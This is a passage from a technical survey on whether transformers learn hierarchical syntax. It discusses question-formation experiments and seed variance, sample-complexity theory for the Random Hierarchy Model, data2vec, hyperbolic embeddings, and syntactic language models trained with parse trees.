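| Any category may follow any other | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

The context-free grammar ranks first on the larger dataset, and transformers trained on that dataset followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly. On the smaller dataset, the grammar without any structure ranks first, and transformers scored about 50%, which indicates no preference for the hierarchical rule. Ahuja and colleagues describe this match as a correlation, and it is based on two datasets.

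The result also depends on counting each sentence type once. The transformers saw 50,000 sentences, an average of about 417 per type. Every repetition multiplies the likelihood but leaves the prior unchanged, so in the small example the regular grammar wins once each sentence occurs five times. In the table, it overtakes the context-free grammar after about 11 repetitions, and after 417 the plain list beats both. A Bayesian learner that counted every sentence would therefore memorise the types, which the transformers did not do. Ahuja and colleagues follow earlier work in counting types, but the calculation doesn't explain the transformers' preference without evidence that transformers weigh their data this way.

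### The mix of sentences and the luck of the seed

The account also predicts that models trained on the same dataset will all learn the same rule, but the outcome varies between seeds. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained models from 50 seeds on each of several versions of the data and traced much of this variation to the copying half.

Whether a model learned the hierarchical rule depended on centre-embedded sentences, in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "The boy who has eaten is happy". Without them, none of the models trained from 50 random seeds learned the rule. When all the copied sentences were centre-embedded, most did. Replacing 1% of those sentences with ones that had no clause between subject and verb made the hierarchical rule markedly less likely. The training data as a whole are therefore not neutral between the possible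 rules, even though the training questions are ambiguous.

Mixed data made training unstable. In some runs the test score swung widely from one checkpoint to the next, while accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. The runs that settled down ended at either 0% or 100% on the test. The number of different tree shapes among the centre-embedded sentences also mattered. With fewer than five, models applied the hierarchical rule only to shapes like those they had seen. With about 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, models reliably adopted the hierarchical rule.

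*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, used 80 seeds per setting and trained for 600,000 steps, twice as long. When 90% of the copied sentences favoured the hierarchical rule, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models reached 100%, but some ended at 0%. The split also appeared in the models' loss, so it isn't an artefact of scoring answers as all-or-nothing.

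An average such as the 76% reported by Ahuja and colleagues may therefore not match any individual model's result. Five seeds are also too few to estimate how often training succeeds. If each run has a 75% chance of succeeding, all five will succeed about 24% of the time, and the method will look perfectly reliable.

In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) independently tested much smaller transformers, with five layers and about 200,000 parameters. Averaged over five runs, the ordinary transformer favoured the right auxiliary as the first word, but its complete questions matched the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. It also preferred the linear rule in a version of the tense task. These models were trained only until they converged, so the results don't refute structural grokking. But they show that scoring only the first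 word of a question, as Murty and colleagues and Ahuja and colleagues did, can overstate how well a model has learned the hierarchical rule. Adding a stack, a form of memory suited to nested phrases, raised the share of fully correct questions to 32%.

### Passing the test without a tree

A high score rules out the rule that moves the first auxiliary, but a model could still pass by counting, as in the owl grammar. For example, it could skip one auxiliary for each preceding "who" or "that" and move the next one. In "The boy who has eaten is happy", this rule skips "has" and moves "is". In the training questions, no relative clause comes before the main auxiliary, so the rule correctly moves the first one. Each relative clause in the dataset has exactly one auxiliary, so the rule also gives the right first word for every test question. It would fail on "The boy who has eaten and has slept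 is happy", where one "who" introduces two auxiliaries, because it would move the second "has". The tense task has a similar weakness, since the main verb always agrees with the first noun.

Failing the test doesn't show that a model lacks tree structure, either. Murty and colleagues found the trees that best approximated each model's internal computation. During training, these trees came close to the correct parses in all the models, including those that failed the test. The trees approximated the computation best at the depth where most seeds passed, which suggests that tree structure and success on the test are connected, but the comparison covered only three depths per task.

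The pruning experiments come closest to linking behaviour with internal structure, because switching off heads changes which auxiliary the model moves. But they show only which heads a rule depends on, not whether those heads count relative pronouns or represent "the boy who has eaten" as a phrase.

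## How much data a hidden tree costs to learn

A transformer can find a hidden tree in plain text, but it may need far more text than a model with the tree built in. Theorists can calculate the difference for the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial grammar that a team led by Francesco Cagnetta introduced in 2024. If a network learns this grammar by predicting tokens, the number of sentences it needs grows exponentially with the number of levels in the tree. If it predicts its own hidden states instead, the number of sentences hardly depends on the number of levels.

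### A grammar small enough to solve by hand

The grammar has $L$ levels of rules and a vocabulary of $v$ symbols at each level. Each symbol has $m$ equally likely rules, and each rule replaces it with $s$ symbols from the level below. A sentence starts from a random root symbol at the top and has $s^L$ tokens after $L$ rounds of replacement. The rules are random, except that no two symbols can produce the same string. At each level, $vm$ of the $v^s$ possible strings are therefore grammatical, a fraction $f = m/v^{s-1}$.

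Here is an example with two levels, three symbols per level, two rules per symbol and two symbols per rule. The rules are hand-picked to keep the numbers simple.

```
P → A B  or  B A        A → x x  or  y z
Q → A C  or  C A        B → x y  or  z x
R → B C  or  C B        C → y x  or  z z
```

P might become A B, and then "y z x y". The grammar produces 24 of the 81 possible strings of four tokens. Since "x x" and "y z" both come from A, exchanging them always gives another sentence with the same root. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) calls such strings synonyms, although the term doesn't refer to meaning here. Learning the grammar amounts to finding the synonyms. Once a learner has sorted the six token pairs into three groups of synonyms, it can rewrite each sentence as two hidden symbols and look for the next level of rules in the same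 way.

A learner that sees only sentences can find these groups by counting which token follows each opening pair:

| Opening pair | Third token is x | Third token is y | Third token is z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x x or y z | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| x y or z x | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| y x or z z | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The first row follows from the rules. B and C are equally likely to follow A. B starts with x or z, and C starts with y or z, so z comes third half the time. "x x" and "y z" share no tokens, but the same tokens follow them equally often, which shows that they belong in the same group.

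The method works only because some strings are missing. If all nine pairs of A, B and C were grammatical ($f = 1$), the first symbol would give no information about the second, and all three rows would be the same.

### Why the signal fades with depth

With few sentences, the counts are noisy. In $P$ sentences, each of the $vm$ grammatical strings occurs at a given place about $P/(vm)$ times, so the measured frequencies are off by about $\sqrt{vm/P}$. Korchinski and colleagues estimate that the true frequencies for strings that are not synonyms differ by about $\sqrt{1-f}/m$. The errors become smaller than the differences once

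$$P \gtrsim \frac{v\,m^3}{1-f}$$

The exponent is the number of rules on the path between the string and the token the learner counts. In "y z x y", one rule turned A into "y z", one put A next to B, and one turned B into "x y". Each rule is a hidden choice among $m$ possibilities, and each multiplies the number of sentences needed by $m$.

Counting rules in this way also shows how much data other training tasks require. Suppose a network is trained on sentences labeled with their roots and has to predict the root. The strings at the bottom are $L$ rules away from the root, so finding their synonyms takes about $m^L$ sentences. After that the task gets easier, because the network can work with hidden symbols closer to the root.

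When a network learns by predicting masked tokens, by contrast, higher levels of the tree take more data to learn. The bottom level takes only about $vm^3$ sentences, because every string has a token close by. To find synonyms among strings of hidden symbols, the network still has to compare those strings with tokens, which are further away at each higher level. Finding the symbols at level $\ell$, counted from the bottom, takes about $vm^{\ell+2}$ sentences, or $vm^{L+1}$ for the highest level below the root.

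Both counts grow exponentially with the number of levels, but so does sentence length, so the counts grow only as a power of the length. Shallow networks probably need far more labelled sentences, about $m^{s^L}$ according to a conjecture in the paper that introduced the grammar. With $m = 8$, $s = 3$ and $L = 4$, that is around $10^{73}$, compared with 4,096 for a deep network.

### A proof for deep networks

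Comparing signal with noise shows when the data contain enough information, but not whether gradient descent will find it. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient descent does find it for one kind of deep network trained on labelled sentences. This takes about $m^L$ sentences, apart from factors that grow more slowly.

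Their network is convolutional, so each layer applies the same weights to every window of its input. The windows match the grammar's groups of $s$ symbols. Ren and colleagues train one layer at a time, from the bottom up, to predict the label from the first group alone. In the example above, a sentence that starts with "x x" or "y z" has the label P or Q, each with probability 1/2. If it starts with "x y" or "z x", the label is P or R. The best prediction is therefore the same for synonyms and different for pairs that aren't synonyms, so the next layer can use it in place of the hidden symbol.

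Training a single layer is a regression problem with one minimum, which gradient descent reliably finds. Most of the proof shows that small errors in one layer do not grow as they pass through the next.

The proof assumes that the network's designers know $s$ and where each group begins, and that strings with different parents lead to sufficiently different label probabilities. It covers only half of the conjecture, since nobody has proved that shallow networks need as many sentences as the team expected. It doesn't cover transformers or networks whose layers all train at once.

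### Transformers against convolutional networks

A convolutional network with windows that match the grammar has part of the hierarchy built in. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) measured how much data this saves in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*. They trained convolutional networks and simplified transformers without feed-forward layers to predict the last token of each sentence. Every training step used new sentences, so the number of steps measured the amount of data.

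In both architectures the loss fell in steps, as the network learned to use longer stretches of the sentence. At each step, the final hidden states became sensitive to another hidden symbol but remained almost unchanged when the researchers merely exchanged synonyms below it. Both networks thus represented the hidden symbols, but the transformers needed more data to find them:

$$P_{\text{convolutional}} \approx \frac{v\,m^{\ell+2}}{1-f}, \qquad P_{\text{transformer}} \approx \frac{v\,m^{2\ell+1}}{1-f}$$

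Here $\ell$ is the number of hidden levels the network has learned to use. The difference arises because a convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so once it finds two synonyms near the end of a sentence, it recognises them everywhere. According to the theory, a transformer has to find them again in distant parts of the sentence, where the path to the last token goes up through $\ell$ rules, across one, and down through $\ell$ more.

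For $v = 16$, $m = 4$ and $s = 2$, the theory predicts that the loss above the minimum falls as $1/P$ for the convolutional network and as $1/\sqrt{P}$ for the transformer. With a hundred times more data, this excess loss would therefore fall to a hundredth of its value for the convolutional network and a tenth for the transformer. The measured curves agreed with these predictions and those for other values of $v$ and $m$.

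Cagnetta and colleagues then tested a network with the same windows as the convolutional network but separate weights for each window. It matched the convolutional network for the first two steps of the loss, then improved at the transformer's slower rate. Most of the convolutional network's long-run advantage therefore came from sharing weights rather than from dividing the sentence into the right groups.

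A built-in hierarchy clearly saves data here, but the conditions favoured it. The windows fit the grammar perfectly, whereas English phrases vary in length and fixed windows would often cut through them. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that attention may have the advantage when the shape of the tree varies. Part of the transformer's handicap may come from predicting only the last token. When Korchinski and colleagues trained transformers on masked tokens from all over the sentence, the exponent was $L+1$, the same as for a convolutional network that has learned every level below the root. This is probably because every string then has a masked token nearby in some of the sentences. Ordinary language models also predict tokens throughout a text, so they may avoid much of this handicap.

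### Predicting hidden states instead of tokens

Token prediction needs more data at higher levels of the tree because the strings the network has to group get further from the tokens it predicts. Korchinski and colleagues avoid this by moving the targets up the tree as well. Once a learner has found the symbols at one level, it predicts those symbols instead of tokens. The path from string to target then always has three rules, and each level takes about $vm^3$ sentences.

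Their algorithm, Iterative Latent Clustering, repeats four steps:

1. Divide the current sequence into groups of $s$ symbols.
2. For each distinct group, count which symbols appear in a neighbouring group with the same grandparent.
3. Put groups with similar counts into the same cluster, with $v$ clusters in total.
4. Replace every group with the number of its cluster, and start again with the shorter sequence.

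The same sentences serve for every level, so the costs do not add up. Korchinski and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds all the levels below the root with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$P \ge C\,\frac{v\,m^3}{1-f}\,\log\frac{Lvm}{\delta}$$

for some constant $C$. The depth appears only in the logarithm, because more levels mean more chances for a mistake. The proof assumes that all grammatical strings are about equally common, that different parents leave distinguishable counts, and that the clustering method tolerates small errors. The algorithm cannot find the roots, because nothing in unlabelled sentences shows which strings share one. On the order of $vm$ labelled sentences are then enough to supply them.

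The table compares the tasks for $m = 8$ and $v = 16$. It leaves out the factor $1/(1-f)$, which is close to 1 for $s = 3$.

| What the network predicts | Formula | Sentences for $L = 4$ | Sentences for $L = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | $m^L$ | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| The last token (transformer) | $vm^{2L-1}$ | 33.6 million | 560 trillion |
| Masked tokens | $vm^{L+1}$ | 524,288 | 2.1 billion |
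| Its own representations | $vm^3$ | 8,192 | 8,192 |

The formulas omit constants that may differ between rows, so the growth from four levels to eight is more reliable than comparisons within a column. Doubling the depth multiplies the data needed for predicting masked tokens by 4,096, but changes the data needed for predicting representations only through the logarithmic factor.

Experiments agreed with the theory. With a standard clustering method on five-level grammars, the number of sentences needed grew as $m^{3.1 \pm 0.3}$. Korchinski and colleagues also built a stack of small neural networks, one for each level below the root. Each network predicts neighbouring symbols, then groups strings with similar predictions. They trained the whole stack by gradient descent and measured an exponent of 2.9. Varying the depth from three to seven levels did not change the number of sentences needed.

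### Why stacking may be unnecessary

The stack has an explicit hierarchy, with a separate module for each level. Korchinski and colleagues also tested data2vec, an existing training method without such modules. It uses two copies of a transformer, a student and a teacher. The student receives a sentence with 15% of its tokens masked, while the teacher receives the full sentence. At each masked position, the student learns to predict the average of the teacher's hidden states over several upper layers. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher improves with a delay.

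On four-level grammars, the number of sentences data2vec needed grew as $m^{2.8}$, close to the predicted $m^3$. When Korchinski and colleagues trained the same transformer to predict the masked tokens themselves, the number grew as $m^5$, as the theory also predicts. They used only one seed per setting, but exponents of 3 and 5 are far enough apart to distinguish.

Their explanation is that data2vec learns the tree by itself, one level at a time, from the bottom up. At first the teacher's hidden states mainly reflect the tokens, so the student learns what it would learn from predicting masked tokens, which is the lowest hidden level. The teacher then picks up this level from the student, so the targets it provides contain that level's symbols. Predicting these teaches the student the next level. As expected from this explanation, exchanging synonyms changed the student's hidden states less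 than switching to an unrelated sentence. The effect appeared at all three levels below the root after a similar number of sentences, proportional to $vm^3$.

The evidence for data2vec is weaker than for the clustering algorithm. The explanation treats training as a series of separate phases and assumes that gradient descent picks up any correlation once it rises above the noise. The data2vec experiments also used grammars with only four levels. Independence from depth has therefore been proved for the algorithm and measured directly for the stack, but only extrapolated for data2vec.

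If the explanation is right, a hierarchy in the training targets greatly reduces the data needed, but nobody has to build it explicitly. Korchinski and colleagues conclude that explicit stacking is "largely redundant". They are referring to H-JEPA, Yann LeCun's proposal to stack several networks that each predict representations at a coarser scale than the one below. They note that attempts to implement it have brought moderate improvements at best.

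The paper's conclusion is about how the amount of data needed grows. Two methods with the same exponent can still differ by a constant factor, and a tenfold reduction in data would matter in practice. The paper also mentions new image and video models that predict representations from several layers, with reported state-of-the-art results. These models do not stack separate networks, but their targets are more explicitly hierarchical than data2vec's.

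### Where real text differs

The calculations depend on several properties that real text lacks:

- **A fixed tree.** As in the earlier experiments with fixed trees, a learner can find the groups without parsing. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart have since extended the theory to trees of varying shape.
- **No ambiguity.** In the earlier fruit-fly grammar, "like bananas" had two possible parents. The words around it would be a mixture of those typical for each, so the clustering algorithm could not assign it correctly to a single parent.
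- **No recursion.** Each level has its own symbols, so a clause cannot contain another clause. English allows this, and therefore has no fixed number of levels $L$.
- **Equally likely rules.** In real text, common words and constructions should take less data than the formulas suggest, and rare ones more.
- **No context beyond the tree.** The topic of a document, for example, creates correlations between distant words that have nothing to do with phrases.

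Nobody can therefore plug values for English into $vm^3$ to calculate how much text a language model could save. The result most likely to carry over to English is that abstract units predict one another better than they predict individual words. Korchinski and colleagues suggest this may be one reason language models train on over 100,000 times as much text as a child encounters, but they have not tested this on natural language. Experiments with parse trees and learned chunks of text can test whether built-in levels save data there.

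### Trees in hyperbolic space

Another proposal for saving data is to have the model represent a hierarchy in hyperbolic space instead of ordinary Euclidean space. The number of nodes in a tree grows exponentially with depth. The room in hyperbolic space also grows exponentially with distance from the centre, while in Euclidean space it grows only as a power of that distance. For example, a circle of radius 10 has a circumference of about 63 in the Euclidean plane and about 69,000 in the standard hyperbolic plane.

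Rawal and Vishwanath (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Hyperbolic Hierarchical Learning*, turn this difference into a claim about data. A tree of depth $R$ in which every node has $m$ children has $m^R$ leaves. If a model places them within a distance $B$ of the centre of a $k$-dimensional Euclidean space, some leaves from different main branches must end up very close together. A function that tells these leaves apart has to change steeply between them. Leaving out constants, its steepness must be at least

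$$\frac{1}{B}\,m^{R/(2k)}$$

Common training methods such as weight decay discourage steep functions. A learner limited to moderately steep functions cannot separate the leaves, while one allowed steeper functions needs exponentially many examples in the worst case. In hyperbolic space, each child's branch can have its own region with a gap around it, so a function with a fixed limit on its steepness can separate the leaves.

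Rawal and Vishwanath then consider a learner that must find an unknown path from the root to a leaf. Each example gives it a depth, a leaf, and a noisy answer to whether that leaf lies on the correct branch at that depth. They prove that about $mR\log m$ examples are enough with a hyperbolic representation, and that no method can succeed with substantially fewer.

But the exponential gap nearly disappears at the widths of language models. A tree with ten children per node and twelve levels has a trillion leaves. For that tree, the factor $m^{R/(2k)}$ is 1,000 in two dimensions, 1.3 in 50 dimensions and 1.007 in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B. *When Curvature Beats Dimension* derives the same factor for how much an embedding in a fixed number of dimensions must distort the distances in a tree. Rawal and Vishwanath cite a study in which Euclidean embeddings caught up with hyperbolic ones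 at around 50 dimensions.

The method behind the $mR\log m$ figure counts the positive answers for each branch at each depth and picks the branch with the most. It does not use hyperbolic geometry either, and would work just as well with Euclidean vectors, as long as every leaf has a different vector and the learner knows which vector belongs to which leaf. The gap therefore depends on restricting the Euclidean learner to functions that are not too steep. The theory also assumes the tree is given, whereas the counts for the Random Hierarchy Model include the data needed to find it.

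Another result by Rawal and Vishwanath does apply at these widths. A tree with $N$ leaves has $N-1$ independent contrasts between branches, and a linear readout from $k$ dimensions can reproduce at most $k$ of them exactly. In a binary tree with 262,144 leaves, a readout from 2,048 dimensions can reproduce all the contrasts in the top eleven levels, but less than 1% of the total. The limit does not generally hold if nonlinear layers follow, although Rawal and Vishwanath say it does, because a nonlinear function can recover any contrast from a single number that differs for every leaf. Hyperbolic geometry does not remove the limit on linear readouts.

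Their paper contains no experiments with language models. *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning* fits probes to language models' hidden states. In DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, Euclidean probes did much worse at the last layer, while hyperbolic probes did not. This is evidence about how to read a hierarchy from an ordinary model, not about how much data a hyperbolic model would need. *Hierarchical Mamba Meets Hyperbolic Geometry* trains a model in hyperbolic space, but the model is not a transformer. Its goal is to produce vectors that capture hierarchical relations between pieces of text, so success would not establish that hyperbolic models predict text better for the same compute. Testing that would require comparing hyperbolic and ordinary models at matched data and compute. The theory gives little reason to expect a large difference at a width of thousands of dimensions.

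## Language models trained with parse trees

Programs called parsers can produce an approximate parse tree for most English sentences, so a language model can be given the trees in training instead of having to find them. These models, called syntactic language models, usually do better on grammar tests than ordinary transformers trained on the same text. But in a comparison of billion-parameter models, the advantage was small, and on other tasks the best model with trees did no better than a model with meaningless filler tokens in their place.

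### How a model can receive a tree

The most direct method writes the tree into the text as brackets. In "owls eat mice", for example, "eat mice" is a verb phrase (VP) inside the sentence (S):

```
plain text                  owls eat mice
brackets                    (S owls (VP eat mice VP) S)
doubled closing brackets    (S owls (VP eat mice VP) VP) S) S)
```

The model treats the brackets as tokens and learns to predict them along with the words. After "(S owls (VP eat", it has to predict whether the verb phrase ends there or continues.

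Transformer Grammars (Sartran et al., 2022) also compose each finished phrase into a single vector, which is why they double the closing brackets. At the first "VP)", the model can attend only to the parts of the phrase, "eat" and "mice", so the hidden state there has to summarise them. At the second, it attends to the summaries and unfinished phrases so far and predicts what comes next. From then on, it can attend to the summary but not to "eat" or "mice". In "the owl that ate the mice sleeps", the model would therefore be unable to attend to "mice" when choosing between "sleeps" and "sleep".

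Other methods leave the text unchanged and use the tree only during training. Tree-Planted Transformers are trained so that their attention reflects distances between words in a dependency tree. In "owls eat mice", for example, "mice" should attend more to "eat" than to "owls", which is one link further away. TreeReg shapes the hidden states instead, by adding a term to the training loss.

Structure-inducing models learn to infer a tree for each sentence without being given any trees. The component that infers them is trained together with the rest of the model to predict words.

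### Which design choices matter

Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*, trained 16 models that compose phrases into vectors. The models covered every combination of four choices:

- whether every phrase has exactly two parts (a binary tree) or can have more
- whether the text contains opening brackets or only closing ones
- whether the main transformer composes the phrases or a small separate module does
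- whether the model hides the parts of a phrase once it has composed them

All the models had 12 layers, like the smallest version of GPT-2, and were trained on newspaper text. Zhao and colleagues compared the 16 models with two others, one trained on plain text and one trained on text with brackets but no composition. The table shows these two and four of the 16.

| Model | Perplexity | Grammar test | Summaries | Dialogue | Milliseconds per token |
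|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17.3 | 64.1 | 18.8 | 10.4 | 5.6 |
| Brackets only | 20.0 | 73.1 | 20.9 | 11.0 | 50.9 |
| Transformer Grammars design | 22.3 | 75.6 | 18.1 | 9.2 | 84.1 |
| The same without hiding | 18.1 | 78.1 | 20.8 | 10.4 | 70.2 |
| Binary trees, separate module, hiding | 24.2 | 82.4 | 16.0 | 9.0 | 27.8 |
| The same without hiding | 20.5 | 80.1 | 20.3 | 10.6 | 26.1 |

The grammar test, syntactic generalization (SG), checks whether a model gives a word a lower probability where that word breaks a rule. The scores for summaries and dialogue measure overlap with texts written by people.

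Hiding the parts of finished phrases had the most consistent effect. It raised perplexity in all eight pairs of models that differed only in this choice, and it lowered summary and dialogue scores in all four pairs that Zhao and colleagues tested on these tasks. However, it improved the grammar score with binary trees. This difference makes sense, because a model can choose the right verb from a summary of "the owl that ate the mice", but to summarise an article it needs the names and details inside the article's phrases.

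The separate module was fast and did well on the grammar test with binary trees. When phrases could have more than two parts, it scored only 41 to 52, well below the plain model. Composition was not essential, since the model with brackets alone scored best on summaries and dialogue. But all the models with trees also received a parse of the article they had to summarise, so their advantage over the plain model may come partly from this extra information.

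Perplexity is the effective number of equally likely candidates for the next word, so lower is better. Every model with trees had a higher perplexity than the plain one, but their true values may be lower than those in the table. These models assign a probability to a sentence together with a tree, so the probability of the sentence alone is a sum over all its trees. "Fruit flies like bananas" has only two readings in the earlier grammar, but longer sentences can have too many trees to sum over. Zhao and colleagues added up the probabilities for 300 trees from a parser for each sentence. Leaving out the rest underestimates the sentence's probability, which raises the reported perplexity.

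### From 100 million to a billion parameters

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, tested the same idea on larger models and more text. They trained models with 100 million and 500 million parameters on BBC News articles (0.8 billion tokens for the 500-million-parameter models), and models with a billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Benepar, a parser trained on news text, produced the trees.

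Brackets make a text longer, and every extra token gives the model another round of computation before the next word. Wang and colleagues tested how much this extra computation alone helps by training other models on text with one or two "pause" tokens after every word or word piece. Pause tokens carry no information about the sentence. Adding two pauses each time makes a text three times as long, which is close to the effect of doubling the closing brackets (3.2 times as long).

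The next table adds a second grammar test, BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing would score 50%. All the models in the table use ordinary attention and can see every earlier token.

| Parameters | Test | Plain text | Brackets | Doubled closing brackets | Two pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | BLiMP | 70.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 72.6 |
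| 500 million | BLiMP | 72.3 | 82.8 | 83.7 | 72.7 |
| 1 billion | BLiMP | 79.7 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 80.4 |
| 100 million | SG | 69.8 | 81.4 | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| 500 million | SG | 80.9 | 83.4 | 80.7 | 78.2 |
| 1 billion | SG | 88.0 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 86.6 |
| 1 billion | Average of 11 other tasks | 53.2 | 53.6 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

The 11 other tasks include reading comprehension, common sense and school science. Doubled closing brackets raised the average score on these tasks by 2.7 points over plain text, but two pauses raised it almost as much. The model with doubled brackets did significantly better than the model with two pauses at answering yes–no questions about a passage, and significantly worse at choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. The two models did not differ significantly on the other nine tasks. Single brackets hardly raised the average over plain text and left it lower than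 one pause did (55.2 with one pause).

On BLiMP, the advantage of brackets over plain text fell from about ten points in the smaller models to about two in the largest. Scores with brackets stayed between 81 and 84, while plain-text scores rose. Model size may not be the reason, because the billion-parameter models also saw about 125 times as much text as the 500-million-parameter ones, and Wang and colleagues caution that their experiments do not isolate the effect of scale. We would expect this pattern if ordinary transformers learn the relevant grammar from text but need more text than models given brackets, as the theory for artificial grammars predicts.

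The same table allows only a rough comparison of sample efficiency, because the corpora differ and the scoring on BLiMP uses candidate trees from the parser, which plain models do not need. The 500-million-parameter models with brackets did better on BLiMP than the plain billion-parameter model, although they had seen less than a hundredth as much text, but they did worse on SG. These experiments did not measure how much text a plain model needs to match a given model with trees, which would require training both on several amounts of the same text.

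The grammar results also vary more than the table suggests. In an earlier set of 500-million-parameter models, trained on a version of the BBC corpus with many repeated articles, brackets raised the BLiMP score from 64.7 to 76.1 but lowered the SG score from 71.1 to 63.1. Among the billion-parameter models, the plain one did best on the agreement part of SG, scoring 88%, compared with 86% for brackets and 81% for doubled closing brackets. The agreement scores are all multiples of 1/57, so the gap between 88% and 86% is probably a single test item. Wang and colleagues trained each of the five larger models only once, and the question-formation experiments showed how much results can differ between seeds.

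Like Zhao and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that hiding the parts of finished phrases does more harm than good outside grammar tests. At 500 million parameters, the Transformer Grammars design scored 20.7 on summaries, against 23.1 for plain text and 23.6 for brackets. But brackets slightly lowered perplexity in this study, from 14.0 to 13.9, after raising it in Zhao and colleagues' study. This could be because Wang and colleagues label their brackets, as in "VP)", while Zhao and colleagues leave them unlabeled, but the corpora and training settings differ too.

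### Correct trees and wrong trees

The best control for a model trained on correct parse trees is a model trained in the same way on wrong trees. A gain over plain text could come from the extra computation that brackets allow, or from the regular pattern they add to the text, rather than from the correct tree. Pause tokens control only for the extra computation.

Zhao and colleagues trained two such models. One used only left-branching trees, which join the first two words and then add one word at a time, as in "(((the owl) ate) mice)". The other used only right-branching trees, as in "(the (owl (ate mice)))". They scored 54.2 and 42.5 on the grammar test, both below the plain model's 64.1. A model with real trees in the same binary format scored 78.1, so the benefit on this test comes from using the correct tree.

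The ranking by perplexity was the opposite, with 21.2 for right-branching trees, 21.9 for left-branching trees, and 22.7 for real binary trees. The bias in the measurement may explain this. A model trained on trees that all have the same shape puts nearly all of a sentence's probability on one tree, so little is lost by leaving out the others. With real trees, the probability is spread over more shapes. Still, these results provide no evidence that correct trees help a model predict words better than wrong ones do.

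As a control, Wang and colleagues moved the brackets to random places without changing the order of the words. They did this only at 100 million parameters. The model trained on this text scored 67.8 on BLiMP, below the plain model's 70.8, but part of the low score may come from testing it on sentences without brackets, unlike its training text. On the yes–no questions, models with shuffled and correct brackets both scored 68.1 after further training for the task, while the plain model scored 66.7, so the correct tree cannot be the reason for that gain.

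Older experiments with recurrent networks gave conflicting results on whether the trees need to be correct. In the question-formation experiments by McCoy and colleagues, a tree-shaped network needed the correct trees to learn the hierarchical rule. But *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer, 2025) cites a 2018 study by Shi and colleagues in which networks with trivial trees outperformed those with syntactic ones. Correct trees may matter mainly for tests that depend on grammar.

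How brackets help is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues suggest that predicting brackets teaches the model where phrases begin and end, that closing brackets give it a place to store a summary of the phrase, or that brackets add computation where it helps most. They tested none of these. Intervening on the hidden states at closing brackets would show whether the model uses a summary stored there.

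### Learning from as much text as a child hears

If ordinary transformers catch up when given enough text, trees should help most when text is scarce. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 10 to 100 million words. The smaller corpora were mostly transcribed speech, and the share of simple written text was larger at 100 million words. Children hear roughly 10 to 50 million words by age five. The "poverty of the stimulus" is Chomsky's argument that this input contains too little evidence for certain rules.

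The benchmark that Yang and colleagues built has nine sets of 500 sentence pairs, covering four of these rules:

- **Question formation.** The main auxiliary moves to the front, as in the question about the boy who has eaten.
- **Islands.** Some phrases do not allow a question word to move out of them, so "What did the owl sleep after eating?" is ungrammatical.
- **Binding.** In "the boy said the girl likes herself", the reflexive has to refer to the girl.
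- **"Wanna".** "Who do you want to laugh?" is fine, but "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not.

Transformers did better than chance on all four rules after 10 million words, even when Yang and colleagues removed the sentences that directly show how question formation and binding work. But they learned less efficiently than children. On question formation, their accuracy was 55% after 10 million words and 52% after 100 million, and guessing would give 50%. GPT-2, which was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, reached 79%. In one study of children, the share of correct questions rose from 38% to 80% between the ages of about three and six. The testing methods differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Training on about as many words as a child hears led ordinary transformers to the hierarchical rule less reliably than training on the artificial datasets did.

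Yang and colleagues then added three biases to a four-layer transformer with about 30 million parameters, trained on 10 million words with three seeds per version:

- **Brackets first.** The model started with 2,000 training steps on strings of matched brackets, which have nesting but no words.
- **Parse trees.** A Tree-Planted Transformer learned to direct its attention according to dependency trees from a parser.
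- **Short memory.** A penalty on attention to distant words shrank by 40% with each pass through the data. The idea comes from a theory that children learn grammar more easily because they can hold only a few words in memory.

The Tree-Planted Transformer did best on three broad grammar benchmarks, including BLiMP, followed by the model with a short memory. Differences on the four rules were smaller and less consistent. Trees helped with question formation and binding but not with islands, where performance improved when a model was trained on brackets first and had a short memory. Yang and colleagues conclude that biases that improve general grammar do not reliably help with the rules at the centre of the debate.

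That conclusion applies to one small model size and one setting for each bias. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the Tree-Planted Transformer trained on separate sentences, like those in the benchmarks, while the other two trained on longer chunks of text. This may have given it an advantage. Yang and colleagues compared the Tree-Planted Transformer with a model without any added bias, not with one whose attention followed wrong trees. We can therefore be less confident that the correct trees caused its gains than we can in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

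### What the trees cost

Adding brackets makes a text about 2.4 times as long, or about 3.2 times if the closing brackets are doubled. At a billion parameters, the model with doubled closing brackets therefore processed roughly three times as many tokens as the plain model. Wang and colleagues did not compare it with a plain model trained on about three times as much text, which would have used the same amount of compute. That comparison would be fairer for English web text, because more of it is easy to find. Where text is scarce, a developer may have no better use for the extra compute than training with brackets.

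Models with trees also generate text more slowly. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, they took about 5 to 15 times as long per word token as the plain model, because they also have to generate brackets and keep track of more than one possible tree. Hiding parts of the text slows generation further, since it often rules out the fastest attention software.

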